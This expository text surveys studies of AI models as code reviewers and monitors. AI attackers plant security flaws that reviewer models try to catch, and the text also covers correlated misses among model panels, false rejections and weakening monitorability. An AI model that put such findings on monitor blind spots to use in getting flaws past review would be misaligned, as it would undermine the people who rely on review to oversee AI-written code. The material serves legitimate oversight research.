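*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured whether reviewers caught planted flaws by testing the code after review, which avoided having to interpret written reviews. The researchers had AI attackers plant security flaws in changes to 14 widely used software libraries. This produced 1,088 valid attacks, each with a small program that triggered the flaw. Three AI agents reviewed every attack without seeing that program, and could edit the code. The researchers then reran the program on the reviewed code. They counted an attack as caught if the program no longer triggered the flaw, unless the reviewer had undone the whole change or broken the build.

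GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85%. All three missed only 28 attacks, or 2.6%. The table shows how many of these were in each setting. Two settings used single changes, with one set much harder than the other. In the third, the reviewer had to check a long run of real maintenance work.

| Material to review | Survived Sonnet 5 | Survived Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
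|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, easier set | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| One change, harder set | 14% | 13% | 5% | 4% |
| 50 to 199 changes | 24% | 17% | 19% | 4% |

The amount of material to review explains part of the difference. Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the attacks in the third set twice. It caught 80% when it saw the full run of changes and 90% when it saw only the relevant ones, although the final code was identical.

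Some attacks survived even though the reviewer rejected the change. GPT-6-Sol missed 100 attacks, but in 79 of them it rejected the change and then repaired the wrong code. Discarding every rejected change would have stopped those 79. However, in about nine out of ten of these cases, GPT-6-Sol didn't identify the planted code in its report. It had objected to something else, and might object to many harmless changes too. Yang, Lee and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless work, so nobody can calculate from these results how reliably a rejection indicates an attack.

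The ranking of reviewers also depends on which software is attacked. Of 106 attacks on the JavaScript engines of two web browsers, Sonnet 5 caught 93 and GPT-6-Sol caught 85.

### What shared misses mean for adding reviewers

Reviewers in *CyberDual* tended to miss the same attacks. 28 attacks survived every reviewer, compared with about four if misses had been independent within each of the three settings. A few mediocre reviewers would make an excellent team if they missed flaws independently, like the two analysts in the earlier example of replication.

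On the harder single changes, Sonnet 5 missed 14% of attacks and Opus 4.8 missed 13%. Their results had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for complete agreement. A value of 0.69 implies that both missed about 10% of the attacks, compared with about 2% if their misses were independent. Adding Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 therefore lowers the miss rate only from 14% to about 10%.

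On the long runs of changes, no pair of reviewers had a kappa above 0.24, and a second Claude reviewer would lower the miss rate from 24% to 8% or less. This may be because reviewers overlook different parts of a long run. In more than a third of the attacks they missed in this setting, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol never looked at any of the planted lines. Reviewers who all read the same short change can fail only by misjudging it, and similar models may misjudge it in the same way.

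A reviewer model from another company helps, but less than its average catch rate suggests. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all the attacks but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 had missed. Part of the gap is because some attacks are hard for all reviewers to catch, whichever company made them.

There is a formula for the value of extra opinions when reviewers vote. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

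k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models joined, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts less than one. This is the same effect that limited the evidence in a long essay whose sentences were correlated.

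*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten judges counting as 3.5 independent ones, but reports that errors are still shared when the model family, prompt style or training run changes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer make more similar errors, and so do more accurate models, so agreement may become weaker evidence as models improve.

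These panels voted on one question at a time rather than searching a long document. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested models on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers and found that they caught surprisingly different ones. This fits the low agreement on long runs of code and suggests that pooling reviewers works best when there is a lot to search.

If any one reviewer's objection blocks a change, pooling reviewers also increases false alarms, which none of these catch rates measure. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of harmless changes would together reject 14% of them. Reviewers whose judgments are correlated would raise fewer extra false alarms but also catch fewer extra flaws.

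### Ordinary bugs

Planted flaws may differ from accidental ones, so Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used bugs that developers had found and fixed in real projects. They asked AI agents to review the change that introduced each bug, without telling them that a bug existed. The test covered 1,000 changes from public projects and 800 from one large company.

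The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of the public cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. The cases were chosen to split evenly between these two groups, so the human reviewers and the agent together caught 82.1% of the bugs. These figures exclude bugs that nobody has found, so the true rates are probably lower.

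Catch rates fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on the company's code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project and fewer were visible in the change itself. Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a few cases they accepted the author's description of what the code did without checking it, much as the developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* trusted their assistants.

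Extra reviews helped only a little. For GPT-5.6 Sol, merging three reviews by different models raised the catch rate by 1 to 4 points, and merging five of its own reviews raised it by about 5 points. Telling it to report more of what it found also added about 5 points, at no extra cost. But the benchmark counts only whether a review names the known bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were wrong.

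### When correct work fails review

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often models missed bugs and how often they rejected correct code, using code that describes computer hardware. Each of its 114 pairs had a correct short module and a buggy one, written to the same specification. Twelve models saw one module at a time and judged whether it was correct without running it. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the twelve models wrongly rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

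| Model | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Rejections that are right if 1 module in 100 has a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 2% |

GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but only because it rejected most of the work it reviewed. The last column applies the base-rate calculation used for text detectors and shows why the reviewer with the highest catch rate can still be nearly useless.

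A reviewer that rejects work readily will also reject some faulty work without identifying the flaw. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty modules as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Asking a model the same question five times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, because three models that Mahmud tested gave the same answer all five times for over 93% of modules. Having the model write out its reasoning before its verdict did help, and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

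### Why the figures differ

Catch rates in these studies run from under 3% to nearly 100%, and much of that range comes from the conditions of the review, including how much time reviewers spend looking for flaws. The developers who missed 94% of sabotage spent their five hours building software, whereas the research auditors spent two hours looking for problems. AI reviewers also catch more when they put in more effort. In the test by Yang, He and colleagues, a small model's catch rate rose from about 36% at its lowest effort setting to 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much.

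Running the code seems to help too. On the harder single changes in *CyberDual*, Opus 4.8 caught 94% of attacks when it ran code and about 70% when it only read. Sonnet 5 wrote no test of its own in 60% of its misses and 27% of its catches. Running the project's existing tests made no such difference, and those tests passed in most of the misses where a reviewer ran them. These comparisons don't prove that testing caused the catches, because a reviewer who already suspects something is more likely to test it. Reviewers rarely run code unprompted, though. In the study of ordinary bugs, running code made up only 8% of the agents' steps.

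A reviewer who expects sabotage will object to more things, and so will catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms. Half the projects in the research audit and half the hardware modules were faulty, a far higher proportion than in ordinary work. *CyberDual* told reviewers that most changes were safe, but also told them which kind of security flaw to look for. A reviewer who has seen a thousand harmless changes in a row and doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect would probably catch fewer flaws.

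The figures also go out of date. The best agent's catch rate for ordinary bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. The systems under review are changing too. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

The type of flaw may matter most. On the 42 hardware designs where Mahmud could compare real and artificial bugs, models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so tests with simple artificial bugs can overstate how well reviewers do. In the research audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro's top five fixes covered nearly all the sabotage that consisted of plain errors in code or mathematics. It did much worse when the flaw was a poor choice of data or settings, and for four flaws of that kind,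 every group of auditors included the correct fix less than 20% of the time. An arithmetic error is wrong whatever the experiment is for, but to recognize a bad choice of data, an auditor has to know what a good experiment on that question would look like. Some of the auditors thought that AI systems were particularly weak at this kind of judgment.
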